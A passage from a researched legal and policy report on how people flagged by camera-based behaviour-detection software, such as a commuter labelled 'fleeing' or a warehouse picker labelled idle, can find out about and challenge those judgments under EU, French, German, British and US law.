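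The CJEU made this route somewhat stronger in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-333/22, 2023). A Belgian man was refused a security clearance because he had taken part in demonstrations, and the police regulator told him only that it had made the necessary checks. The court held that such an answer is a binding decision that the person must be able to challenge. A judge must be able to examine the grounds and evidence behind it, including material the person may not see.

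### What the passenger-records ruling adds

The most useful EU judgment for the runner is the earlier *Ligue des droits humains* judgment (C-817/19, 2022), in which the CJEU upheld the Passenger Name Record Directive but read it narrowly. Under the directive, software compares airline booking data with "pre-determined criteria" to pick out travellers who might be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

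The court held that "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. It reasoned more broadly that the way artificial intelligence works may make it impossible to understand why a program produced a particular match, which could deprive people of an effective remedy in court.

The facts resemble a camera control room in that a trained official has to review each match before anyone acts on it. In 2018 and 2019, such reviews showed that the software had wrongly matched at least five out of six people it identified. To ensure that human review was more than a formality, the CJEU required objective criteria for the reviewers and records of their work, so that others could check whether they were consistent.

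It also required that, during the administrative procedure, the affected person be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work well enough to decide whether to sue, though the authorities may keep the exact criteria secret at that stage. If the person sues, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The person must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at stake. These requirements go beyond Article 14 of the Law Enforcement Directive because they rest on the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

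The court's ban on self-learning systems interprets a phrase in one directive, and most camera-based activity recognition wouldn't breach it anyway. The French software did not learn during use, and in Mannheim people retrain the models. But a neural network whose weights never change can be just as hard to explain as one that updates itself. The court's reasoning about opacity therefore applies to more systems than its ban does, and a lawyer for someone flagged for running would rely on that reasoning. The police would reply that an airport match leads to a formal decision about a named traveller, while their alert only shows an officer where to look. That reply is weaker if the officer then sends a patrol to search the runner.

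### France: a list of events, extended again and again

France regulates the software in more detail than most countries. Article 10 of the 2023 Olympic law, which authorized the trial, leaves the list of detectable events to a government decree. Running is not on the list, and the nearest event, a sudden crowd movement, requires a crowd. A runner in Paris could therefore argue that an alert about him alone had no legal basis, without having to dispute its accuracy.

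*Commentaire Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), the official commentary on the review of the law by the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, describes the law's other safeguards. The software may only draw attention to an event. Its alerts cannot by themselves justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. The software may not use face recognition or biometric data that identify people, or connect automatically to other databases. The prefect, who represents the state in each département, must authorise each use in an order that gives reasons and names the event, area and duration. Under the 2023 version, an order lasted at most a month, though the prefect could renew it, and a judge could suspend it in urgent proceedings.

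The court upheld the article with one reservation, that the prefect must end an authorisation as soon as its conditions no longer hold. It also found that analysing images automatically greatly increases the amount and precision of the information they yield, and so needs its own safeguards. This helps anyone who wants to challenge such a system, because the police can't justify it by arguing that the cameras were already there.

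Article 10 forbids any decision based on an alert alone, but this safeguard also puts the runner outside the protections for automated decisions. In 2018 the same court approved decisions that French authorities take about individuals by algorithm alone, on condition that the decision mentions the algorithm, the person can learn its main characteristics, and a human reconsiders the case on appeal. For these decisions, authorities can't use algorithms that revise their own rules without supervision. Because the runner's stop officially rests on an officer's judgment, none of these conditions applies, including the duty to mention the algorithm.

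Article 10 requires the body running the software to keep a register of what followed each alert and who had access to it. An amendment to a bill on shop cameras, published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, contains the same duty. Such a register could connect an alert at 17.38 with a patrol at 17.40, which is what the runner needs to prove, but the law does not guarantee that he can see it.

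The experiment was due to end in March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it through a transport security bill, but the Conseil constitutionnel struck out the extension because it was unrelated to the bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to the court. A law of 20 March 2026 on the next Winter Olympics revived the experiment until the end of 2027. Weeks later, the government proposed a public order bill, known as "Ripost", that would extend it until the end of 2030.

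In June 2026 a committee of the Assemblée nationale deleted the camera extension by adopting *Amendement N°CL513* (K/Bidi and Faucillon, 2026), in which two opposition members called the first trial a partial failure. The government restored it in July, arguing in *Amendement N°907* (Assemblée nationale, 2026) that more varied and more frequent use would teach the evaluators more, and that the Senate's own report on the trial had recommended a wider scope. Parliament adopted the bill that month. On 14 August the Conseil constitutionnel approved most of the law but struck down several provisions, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026). The camera extension remained in the law as Article 50.

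In *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, Thomas Dumortier (2026), legal adviser to France's national human rights commission, objects that the authorities treated the lack of convincing results as a reason to extend the experiment. The government has a point that the heavily policed Olympics were a poor test. But if good results justify keeping the software and poor results justify testing it longer, no result can end the experiment. The Conseil constitutionnel said in 2023 that lawmakers would have to consider the software's effectiveness before making it permanent, but they can put that off as long as the law calls it an experiment.

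Article 50 also changes what a flagged person can challenge. The old law covered only sports, leisure and cultural events. The new one adds political events, such as summits, and buildings and public places that face a particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister will list these places by order. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) warns that authorisations can now last three months and that prefects can renew them without limit. In the final text published by the Assemblée nationale, the three-month limit applies only to exceptional circumstances. For permanent sites, the authorisation lasts as long as the one for the cameras themselves, which under French law can be five years.

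Under the monthly system, the prefect had to justify the software in each new order, and opponents could challenge each order in court. If the minister lists the runner's station as a permanent site, there may be only one order in five years, signed long before the software flagged him. The prefect must still suspend the order once its conditions are no longer met, so a passenger could ask for a suspension and sue if the prefect refuses.

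### Baden-Württemberg: patterns that point to a crime

Mannheim's system runs under section 44 of Baden-Württemberg's police act, which allows the police to film public places where crime is markedly higher than elsewhere in the municipality and where they have reason to expect further crime. They may analyse the recordings automatically, but only to recognise patterns of behaviour that point to a criminal offence.

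People can learn in advance from the French list which events the software looks for. The German wording lets the police and the developers choose the events, as long as they are connected with crime. The runner can still argue that running for a train doesn't point to a crime, and a system that alerted officers to everyone who ran would be hard to defend under this section. A man whose hug the software mistook for choking can't make that argument, because choking is an offence. The act allows the software to look for choking and doesn't limit how often it may be wrong.

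Someone flagged by a police camera will find it hard to prove that an alert came first if the police keep no standard log of alarms, as in Mannheim in 2023.

German constitutional law may let people challenge police software that has never flagged them. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a motorist's challenge to police number-plate scanners in Bavaria. It held that a scan interferes with the driver's rights even when it finds no match and the system deletes the data immediately. By that reasoning, anyone who regularly crosses a square monitored by behaviour-detection software can ask a court whether the system is lawful, without waiting for a false alert.

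In 2023, the court addressed learning software more specifically when it struck down rules in Hesse and Hamburg on police data analysis. It cited the passenger-records ruling and said that using self-learning systems could interfere more seriously with people's rights, partly because nobody may be able to trace how the systems reached a result.

### From the alert to the courtroom

Suppose the officers who search the runner's bag find a folding knife in a zone where the police have banned weapons, and prosecutors charge him. He is now in more trouble, but he is immediately in a better position to find out about the camera's flag and challenge it.

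The case file may still not mention the software, just as SNCF's report on the person in the railway tunnel left it out. An officer could write in good faith that "the control room observed a man running", and the defence would have to guess that software played a part and ask. The directive requires the police to log each consultation and disclosure of data in their automated systems, with its time, its justification and, as far as possible, the person responsible. The logs may be used for only a few purposes, including criminal proceedings, where they could show that an officer opened the forecourt camera in the same second that an alert arrived.

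The recording is more likely to survive because it is evidence. French law limits storage of police camera footage to a month unless it is needed for a criminal investigation. Baden-Württemberg's limit is four weeks, and Mannheim has kept its recordings for only 72 hours. Investigators may also run further software on stored footage, which would give the defence a second set of labels to question. In France they can do this in response to a judicial request, under the supervision of the data protection authority CNIL, according to a report by the Assemblée nationale.

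Access to the file no longer depends on data protection law, which lets member states leave it to criminal procedure. A 2012 EU directive on information in criminal proceedings entitles suspects and accused people, or their lawyers, to the material evidence that the authorities hold, whether it helps or harms their case. That should include the clip and the alert, but it is less clear whether it includes the model, which the supplier may hold and the police may never have seen.

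In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that a teacher's trial had been unfair. Turkish courts had convicted him of belonging to a terrorist organisation, relying mainly on data that showed he had used a messaging app called ByLock. They did not give him the raw data or respond properly to his request for an independent examination. If a prosecutor used the label "fleeing" as evidence of guilt, the runner could also demand the raw data and an independent examination.

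If an alert leads officers to search someone and find a knife, the prosecutor probably wouldn't need the alert to prove the offence. The knife is the evidence, and the alert only explains how the officers came to find it. The defence would want to examine the software to show that the stop was unlawful, but in Germany evidence from an unlawful search is not automatically inadmissible. Judges weigh the seriousness of the breach against the public interest in prosecution, so a conviction could stand even if the defence successfully challenged the alert.

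### How American courts have handled disclosure

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court let the defence examine the source code of TrueAllele, a program the prosecution had relied on. TrueAllele calculates how likely it is that a DNA mixture contains a particular person's DNA. The company regarded the code as a trade secret, so the court granted access under a protective order, which let experts look for errors but not publish what they saw. This is close to the CJEU's solution for credit scores, except that in *Pickett* the defence's own expert sees the code.

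*State v. Arteaga* (2023) is closer to the runner's case. Police investigating a robbery had a surveillance camera still searched with face recognition software, then showed witnesses photographs that included the man the search had suggested. The state argued that the software had only provided a lead, since the prosecution relied on the witnesses. The court still ordered the state to disclose information about the system, including its identity, design and error rates, because the defence might use it to cast doubt on the investigation and the witnesses' identification.

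A European judge could apply the same reasoning to an activity alert. An officer who reviews a clip labelled "fleeing" has read the software's suggestion before watching, much as the witnesses saw a photograph that software had chosen. The software's error rate on that camera therefore affects how much weight the officer's impression deserves.

Whether an alert justifies a stop is a separate question. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), police in Peoria, Illinois, had stopped a car after ShotSpotter, a network of microphones, reported gunfire. The majority of a federal appeals court panel upheld the stop based on all the circumstances, including emergency calls and the fact that the car was leaving the scene. It did not decide whether an alert alone would have been enough, and the officers on the forecourt had an alert and a man in a hurry.

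### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old pupil was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating crisps, and Omnilert software that scans the school's camera footage for guns wrongly flagged the packet as a weapon. Police arrived in several cars, pointed guns at him, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, but found nothing.

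The software recognises objects rather than activities, but a human reviewer was supposed to protect him, just as an officer is supposed to protect the runner. The school district's security staff reviewed the picture, saw no gun and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise the alert had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert expressed regret but said the process had functioned as intended, because its software is meant to pass possible threats to people for quick verification.

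That defence is right about the software's job, which is also the problem, because the job is too narrow. A system that produces alerts also needs a way to recall them and send the correction to everyone who received them. A person who wants to contest a stop should ask for the whole chain of messages as well as the label and the score, since the most important document in this case was the cancellation.

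The pupil learned within minutes why he had been flagged, because officers showed him the picture, and anyone could see that it contained no gun. A picture would help the runner less, because he was in fact running. To challenge the flag, he would need to know that the system had labelled him "fleeing", and he would need an officer willing to look at his ticket.

### Britain's planned law

British police use activity recognition under general law. In December 2025 the Home Office, the interior ministry, opened a ten-week consultation on a dedicated legal framework for facial recognition and similar technologies. It asked whether the framework should also cover software that recognises objects or infers what people are doing or feeling from their appearance or movements. It also proposed a regulator to oversee police use.

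For the runner, the law's scope matters more than any single safeguard. If the law covers only tools that identify people, it will not cover software that labels them as fleeing, much of which probably also falls outside the high-risk class of the EU's AI Act. If it covers inferences about what people are doing, it would be one of the few laws anywhere to regulate the judgment that harmed him.

An officer in England and Wales who searches someone in the street must tell them the grounds and normally make a written record, and the person searched can ask for a copy within three months. An honest record of the runner's search would have to include the camera in the grounds, though the officer might leave out the software. People whose identity is checked in France generally get no written record. Police in Bremen, in northern Germany, give people a receipt stating the reason if they ask for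 one.

In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of a civil liberties campaigner who had challenged the force's use of live face recognition. The system had probably scanned him in a shopping street and at a demonstration, though no officer had stopped him. He won partly because the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data confidential, which the judges accepted might be understandable commercially, but they held that this didn't relieve the force of its duty. A force that buys behaviour detection software would face the same question of bias, for example against homeless people or wheelchair users.

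The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives people rights against the police much like those against employers when software alone makes a decision. The police can suspend these rights, for example to protect an investigation, if a human reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Like Article 11, these rights do little for someone flagged by an alert that an officer has reviewed.

### People the police stop but never charge

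The runner in the original story had no knife, and the officers rightly let him go. After that, he had fewer ways to find out what had happened than the man they charged did.

If he had been charged, he would have had a lawyer, a case file and a judge who has to look at the evidence. Because he wasn't, he has to start proceedings himself, for a harm as small as a missed train, and pay for them until he wins. The police no longer need the recording, so the system deletes it, perhaps within three days. He may not think to ask for it in time, because he doesn't know about the software.

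The runner could argue that the police should have told him about the alert. In *Bezirkshauptmannschaft Landeck* (C-548/21, 2024), Austrian police had tried to unlock a man's phone without telling him, and he learned of it only when an officer testified in court. The CJEU held that the authorities must inform a person of such an attempt as soon as doing so can no longer endanger the investigation, because otherwise the person can't use their right to a remedy. The investigation of the runner ended when the officers closed his bag, so telling him could no longer endanger it. But searching a phone can expose a person's whole private life, and a court may think that an alert about ten seconds on a forecourt doesn't require individual notice.

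If he does sue, the judge will ask whether the officers had sufficient grounds for the stop. The software's mistake matters only if it undermines those grounds, which it hardly can where officers need no particular cause to stop someone, as at Kottbusser Tor. In Germany he also needs a continuing interest in having a court declare a finished stop unlawful, such as the risk that it will happen again. A commuter who passes the same camera every morning has a good claim to such an interest, but a tourist probably doesn't.

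It is hard to win a discrimination claim over a single police stop. In *Seydi and Others v. France* (2025), six men told the European Court of Human Rights that French police had checked their identity because of their origin. Only one succeeded. The police had stopped him three times in ten days, and the French government could not justify the stops. He won because of that pattern, but people flagged by a camera rarely see whether their own alerts form one. The people most exposed to repeated alerts, such as those who sleep in view of the cameras, are also the least likely to write to a data protection officer.

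Dumortier describes a similar problem with measures France took against individuals before the Olympics, many of which relied on intelligence notes that named no sources. The people affected couldn't check or contest the allegations, which in his view came close to presuming them guilty. An alert is easier to check than an anonymous note because somebody could replay the clip, but only until the system deletes it.

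The directive addresses this imbalance by letting the runner complain to the regulator free of charge and authorise a non-profit organisation to represent him. If the police broke data protection rules, he can also claim compensation, including for non-financial harm. A regulator that collects complaints from one station can compare them with the logs and count how many alerts led to a stop and in how many of those stops the police found anything. No single passenger can do this, and the regulator can't either without logs.

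## What can a worker judged by a camera find out and challenge?

The picker can complain to a regulator, ask a works council or union for help, or go to an employment court. Most of the known cases are about whether an employer may monitor staff in a certain way, and very few are about whether software judged a particular worker correctly.

### Fines for watching staff

The best-known European case concerned pauses much like hers, though they were recorded by scanners rather than cameras. In December 2023 the French regulator CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large French warehouses, €32 million. Staff there scan the items they handle, and CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes three indicators that Amazon calculated from the scans. One flagged a scanner that was inactive for ten minutes or more, another flagged gaps of one to ten minutes, and the third, called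 "Stow Machine Gun", flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. CNIL objected that staff might have to justify every interruption. Cameras were a small part of the case. Amazon had not properly informed staff and visitors about them, and several people shared one weak password to the video software.

In December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026). It held that the indicators served Amazon's legitimate interests and did not intrude too far on staff. PPC Land reports that the court accepted the ten-minute indicator partly because it did not count shorter pauses or affect legally guaranteed breaks. The court did agree with CNIL that keeping all the indicators for 31 days was unlawful. In Germany, the administrative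 court in Hanover allowed Amazon in February 2023 to keep recording the performance of its staff in Winsen, despite an order against it from the state's data protection authority.

After these rulings, an employer can probably record that a picker's scanner was idle for eleven minutes, but Amazon's own defence would help her dispute what the pause means. Amazon explained that the ten-minute indicator exists to find "continued and abnormal failure" in its supply chain, and offered to raise the threshold to 30 minutes. On that account, an alert about a picker is a reason to check for a fault in the supply chain, such as a stopped conveyor. If her employer has given the same purpose in its privacy notice, she can argue that it may not use the alert to discipline her, because the GDPR restricts the use of data for a new, incompatible purpose.

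A camera is harder to justify than a scanner. CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) states that permanently filming employees is a breach except in exceptional circumstances, such as specific security or theft problems. Filming one French picker at her station all day is therefore probably unlawful, however the software labels her. A scanner could still lawfully record the same eleven minutes.

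In December 2024, CNIL fined a real estate company €40,000 over its use of cameras and software to monitor employees. According to Lewis Silkin (2025), two cameras continuously recorded pictures and sound in work and break areas, and software on employees' computers logged inactivity whenever they did not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time of between 3 and 15 minutes. The company could deduct these periods from employees' pay if they did not justify them or make up the time. CNIL pointed out that someone who isn't typing may be in a meeting or on the phone. Of these decisions, this one is the closest to the picker's complaint, because CNIL rejected the inference that an employee who isn't moving isn't working.

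| Employer | What recorded the staff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon France Logistique | Handheld scanners | €32 million in 2023, €15 million on appeal |
| French real estate company | Two cameras with sound, and computer software | €40,000 in December 2024 |
| Samaritaine, a Paris department store | Hidden cameras with sound in stockrooms | €100,000 in September 2025 |
| Amazon Italia Logistica | A staff data platform, and four cameras near toilets and break areas | Ban on using the data, February 2026 |
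| Municipality of Coccaglio, Italy | Cameras protecting a warehouse | €6,000 in February 2026 |
| Minimarket in Jesi, Italy | Cameras able to monitor staff | €1,000 in March 2026 |
| Public and Private Domain SA, Romania | Body cameras | €3,000 in March 2026 |
| Riedl Precision, Slovenia | Covert software on work computers | €71,474 in April 2026 |

CNIL's *Hidden cameras* (2025) reports that employees discovered the Samaritaine's cameras, which looked like smoke detectors. The smaller fines of 2026 appear in Enforcement Tracker's *Comune di Coccaglio*, *Euro Bangla Minimarket in Jesi* and *Public and Private Domain SA*, and in Holzhofer's *71.474 Euro Bußgeld gegen RIEDL PRECISION*. CNIL also issued three fines of between €7,500 and €20,000 over video surveillance in early 2026, but its list of sanctions doesn't show whether the people filmed were staff.

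The Italian order against Amazon affects more than 1,800 employees at a warehouse north-east of Rome, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog bans Amazon logistics unit from using staff personal data* (2026). The regulator issued it twelve days after inspectors left the site, and Il Sole 24 Ore reports that it also covers Amazon's other Italian logistics centres if they use the same platform in a similar way. The regulator stopped the use of the data first and then continued its investigation, which is much faster than imposing a fine. The French real estate case took about two years from complaint to sanction, and the Amazon scanner case took six years from the first inspection to the final ruling.

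None of the cases in the table was decided over software that labels what people are doing on video. A complaint about such software would be new to most regulators, and few complaints of any kind lead to a sanction. CNIL received 20,150 complaints in 2025 and issued 83 sanctions, according to its *Annual report*. CNIL didn't necessarily ignore the rest, because most complaints don't call for a fine and some can end in an order to comply. But complaints matter for small employers in particular. whereismyprivacy's *France built a GDPR fining machine, and it runs on complaints* reports that 19 of 23 sanctions under CNIL's simplified procedure in the first half of 2026 began with one.

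If the picker complained, CNIL could order her employer to take the camera down or to keep the footage for less time. It could also find that the record that lists her as idle is inaccurate, but it would have to look at the conveyor to do so. It can't cancel a written warning, and any fine goes to the state.

### Cameras that watch the driver

Cameras inside lorries and delivery vans are the closest existing equivalent to the picker's camera, because the software labels what the driver is doing and the label can affect the driver's pay within days. Products differ, but the usual sequence is as follows.

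1. Software finds the driver's face and estimates where the head and eyes point. It also looks for objects such as a phone or a fastened seat belt.
2. It records an event when a condition lasts longer than a set time, for example when the driver's eyes leave the road for more than two seconds above a certain speed.
3. The camera beeps and saves a clip of several seconds, which goes to the fleet manager. Some suppliers have their own staff check clips first.
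4. The event counts towards the driver's score, usually as a rate per trip or per distance driven, and serious events may weigh more.

The last step can magnify a mistake. Suppose a fleet scores drivers by events per 100 trips, and the software wrongly flags each driver once a week. That one mistake gives a driver who makes five trips a week a score of 20, and a part-timer who makes two a score of 50.

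In 2021 Lauren Kaori Gurley reported in Vice on the Netradyne cameras that Amazon had installed in its American delivery vans. Drivers told her that the system flagged them when another car cut in front of them, which it treated as following too closely, and when they looked at a side mirror. These events lowered the scores on which their bonuses depended. The interviews don't show how common the errors were. But checking mirrors is part of driving safely, and software that measures only how long a driver's eyes are off the road ahead can't distinguish a mirror check from distraction. Facial features can also cause errors. In 2022 a Chinese car reviewer complained that the software in his XPeng mistook his narrow eyes for a sign that he had fallen asleep.

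A driver who wants to appeal has an advantage over the picker, because the system has saved a clip. If it also saved the view of the road, a manager can see the other car cutting in. But Amazon's American van drivers mostly work for small delivery firms, and Amazon sets the scorecard it uses to judge those firms. A driver's manager may agree with him and still have to persuade Amazon to change the score. In the EU, the driver could use the rights of access and correction described earlier against the delivery firm, Amazon or both, depending on who decides how to use the data.

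The court rulings on cameras pointed at workers have mostly been about being filmed, and not about wrong scores:

- In 2024 a US federal appeals court sided with Stern Produce, a food distributor in Arizona. A driver had covered the camera in his cab during lunch, and a manager texted him that this was against company rules. The National Labor Relations Board had ruled that the text suggested the company was spying on union activity. The court disagreed, because drivers knew that the cameras might be on.
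- In 2022 a federal court in Illinois let a lorry driver's claim against the camera supplier Samsara go ahead. He argued that the software scanned the geometry of his face without the written consent that Illinois law requires.
- In the same year a Dutch court ruled against the American software company Chetu, which had dismissed a remote worker in the Netherlands for refusing to leave his webcam on all day. The court found the filming disproportionate and awarded him €50,000 in compensation, besides unpaid wages.

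The Illinois law allows damages of $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, far more than most drivers would lose from being wrongly flagged. But the amount doesn't depend on whether the software flagged the driver correctly, so these claims can make a camera expensive for a company without anyone checking whether it was right.

### The safety case

Employers have a serious reason for using these cameras, since distracted and tired drivers kill people. Amazon said accidents fell by 48% in its trial of the cameras. In a US government study published in 2010, Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of Virginia Tech followed two haulage companies that combined cab cameras with coaching. The rate of risky events fell by more than a third at one company and by about half at the other.

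Neither result comes from a comparison with similar drivers who had no cameras, so other changes at the companies might explain part of the fall. Jennifer Bell and her colleagues at NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety, made that comparison in 2017. They had a control group, a group that got only a warning light in the cab, and a group that got the light and coaching from a supervisor who used the video. The light alone made no significant difference, but drivers who also got coaching drove significantly more safely than the control group.

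The evidence suggests that much of the benefit depends on a supervisor seeing the clip. This weakens the case for the simplest compromise, a camera that beeps at the driver and reports to nobody, which the Commission's draft guidelines would leave out of the high-risk class. However, the supervisors in the study used clips to coach people, so it does not support cutting pay or issuing warnings automatically. A driver who expects punishment also has more reason to cover the lens.

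There is less evidence on accuracy. In 2023 Virginia Tech's transport institute tested cameras from three suppliers, and Motive's caught 86% of the unsafe behaviour staged in the test, far more than those from Lytx and Samsara. Motive paid for the test, and Samsara disputed it. Suppliers rarely publish the share of recorded events that are false alarms.

### Platform workers have a law of their own

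The Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) protects people who work through apps, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers, including the self-employed. It contains the EU's most detailed rules on automated management, and it covers systems that only support decisions as well as systems that make them. It therefore avoids the question of how far a human was involved, which often decides claims under Article 22 of the GDPR, as it did in the dispute over Uber's suspensions.

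A platform must tell workers which systems monitor them, what these systems record, and the main parameters used in decisions and how much each one counts. If a decision restricts, suspends or ends a worker's account, refuses payment or has a similar effect, the platform must give written reasons by the day it takes effect. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to give a precise, reasoned written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. It must also act to prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.

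The directive also bans some uses of data outright. Platforms may not process data on a person's emotional or psychological state, and this ban has no exception for safety, unlike the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work. They also may not process private conversations, collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work, or use data to predict whether someone will join a union. Had it applied, the ban on collecting data outside working time would have settled the lunch-break dispute over a vehicle camera at Stern Produce.

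Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. A directive doesn't by itself bind a private company, so if a courier's state is late, he can't demand the two-week answer from the platform under the directive alone. He can ask a court to read existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, or sue the state for his loss.

The picker gets nothing from this law, because a company that employs people in its own warehouse is not a platform. If she had instead booked the shift through an app that assigns warehouse work by algorithm, and the app company had blocked her account after the idling alert, it would owe her written reasons. But the camera and the conveyor belong to the warehouse, so a reviewer at the app company would have to ask the warehouse what happened, and the two-week deadline does not oblige the warehouse to answer. This route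 would still bring her closer than the GDPR does to an explanation of what happened at the conveyor, because the app company's answer has to address her objection.

Some national rules also cover employees outside platform work. Since 2021, Spanish law has required every company to tell its works council about the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions.

### Works councils and union agreements

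A works council is a body that employees elect to represent them within a company. In Germany, it must agree before an employer introduces technical equipment to monitor behaviour or performance, under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act. The Act refers to equipment "designed" for monitoring, but the Federal Labour Court has long held that the rule covers equipment capable of monitoring, so an employer can't avoid it by buying a camera for safety. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. A works council that has to assess AI may also call in an expert at the employer's cost.

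French employers must consult the works council and inform staff before monitoring them, as Flichy Grangé's *The French Data Privacy Authority (CNIL) imposes a 100 000€ fine* (2025) explains, but they don't need the council's consent. In Italy, an employer needs a union agreement or permission from the labour inspectorate for cameras that can monitor staff. The minimarket in Jesi had no permission and apparently didn't know it needed it.

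These rules work at a point where an individual can do nothing, which is before the camera goes up. A German works council could make the following conditions for agreeing to the picker's camera:

- The software sends no idling alert while the conveyor's own sensor reports a stop.
- Nobody issues a warning because of an alert without first speaking to the worker.
- The employer deletes alerts after a few days, unless the worker asks to keep them.
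- The works council gets a monthly count of alerts, and of how many the supervisors dismissed.

The first condition would have prevented the case. The employer would only have had to connect two systems it already owns and involve someone who knows that conveyors jam, which warehouse staff know better than the supplier does. Nobody would have had to explain the neural network. The last condition would show the council how often supervisors reject the software's judgment.

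American unions can win similar terms in contracts. The 2023 agreement between the Teamsters and the parcel company UPS bars the company from recording drivers with inward-facing cameras, so drivers don't need to contest individual clips.

Most German private-sector employees lack the collective protection of a works council because their colleagues never elected one. Where a council exists, it can agree to poor terms, but the CJEU held in *K GmbH* in December 2024 that works agreements on staff data must meet all the GDPR's requirements and that courts can fully check whether they do. In 2017, the Federal Labour Court had already struck down a scheme imposed by a conciliation board because it continuously tracked the output of insurance staff.

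The promises in an agreement may also be weaker than they look. In 2023 the Federal Labour Court ruled on the dismissal of a foundry worker accused of leaving before a shift he was paid for. The evidence came from a visible camera at the gate. A sign said that the company kept footage for 96 hours, but the employer had gone back to much older recordings. The court held that footage from open surveillance can be admissible evidence of deliberate misconduct even if the employer broke data protection law, and that a works agreement can't bar a court from using it.

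### State rules in the United States

American workers have no general right like the GDPR's, but some states have started to fill the gap. From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations require larger businesses to notify workers before using technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in decisions such as dismissal or the allocation of work, and to explain the logic on request. Workers can also opt out, with exceptions, including when the employer offers an appeal to a human. These rules don't apply if a supervisor properly reviews the alert, much as under Article 22. The California law that would help the picker most regulates warehouses rather than AI. Since 2022 it has entitled warehouse workers to a written description of any quota, and those who think a quota has cost them a legal break can ask for 90 days of their own speed data. Colorado passed a broader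 AI law in 2024, which promised people who suffer an adverse decision a statement of reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human. Lawmakers postponed it from February to June 2026 under business pressure to narrow it, so a worker in Denver would need to check which version applies.

### Taking the warning to court

An employment court has to decide whether the picker did something that deserved a warning, and the conveyor is central to that question. The court doesn't have to decide whether the software was accurate, or even whether the employer was allowed to use it.

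In France, an employer must give the reasons for a sanction in writing, though it may issue a simple warning without hearing the worker first. The labour court can annul a sanction that is unjustified or disproportionate, and it must resolve any remaining doubt about the facts in the worker's favour. In Germany, an employee can demand that the employer remove a warning from her file if it rests on false claims, and the employer must prove the claims. She can also add her own statement to the file.

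The picker would call the mechanic as a witness and ask the court to order the employer to produce the repair log. If the log shows that the belt stopped at 10:13 and started again at 10:26, there is little left to support the label "not working". The employer's best answer would be that she should have reported the jam or picked goods by hand in the meantime. That may be fair, but it is a different accusation from the one in the letter, and the court can ask whether anyone had ever told her to do either.

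Even if the camera was unlawful, a court might still admit the footage. France's highest civil court accepted in December 2023 that a judge may admit unlawfully obtained evidence if it is indispensable and the intrusion is strictly proportionate to the aim. The German court took a similar approach to the foundry worker. She may not want the footage excluded anyway, since it could prove that the belt stood still.

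Cost is the larger obstacle. In German labour courts of first instance, each side pays its own lawyer, even if it wins, so a union member with free legal help is far more likely to contest a warning than a colleague without it. A worker doesn't have to sue at once, because if her employer later relies on the warning to dismiss her, the court will examine it then. By that time the footage will probably be gone and the mechanic may have left, so she should ask for a copy of the repair log on the day the warning arrives.

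## Do explanations help people overturn a wrong judgment, and what else do they need?

The picker could probably win her case with the repair log even if nobody explained the software to her. An explanation could still help by showing her supervisor the mistake before he signs the warning, or by giving her something to use in her reply. Researchers have often tested whether explanations help reviewers, but hardly ever whether they help the person under review.

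### When explanations help a reviewer

The experiment closest to a control room used videos of people cooking. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, asked 160 online workers 20 yes-or-no questions about the videos, such as whether someone had cut an orange on a plate. They split the workers into four groups, which received different kinds of help:

- no AI system at all;
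- the system's answers, which were right for 16 of the 20 questions;
- the same answers with the system's real explanations, which marked the relevant parts of the video and gave scores for the action, the object and the place;
- the same answers with explanations that belonged to other questions.

People who saw the real explanations made fewer mistakes and worked faster than people who saw only the system's answers. The answers alone gave no significant advantage over working without the system. A police control room officer whose screen shows only an alert and a camera number is in much the same position as the people who saw only answers.

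People who saw the mismatched explanations made more mistakes than both people who saw no explanation and people who had no AI. They answered quickly and often rejected the system's correct answers, so their problem was too little trust.

The software is old, but the result is mainly about people. It supports RATP's side of its disagreement with SNCF over whether to show staff where in the picture the software had detected something. However, the set-up favoured explanations, because participants learned the correct answer after every question, which supervisors rarely do, and cutting an orange is easy to see. Even then, the groups that had seen explanations were no better than the group that hadn't at predicting the system's answers to 20 new questions. The explanations helped people check individual answers but did not teach them when to distrust the system.

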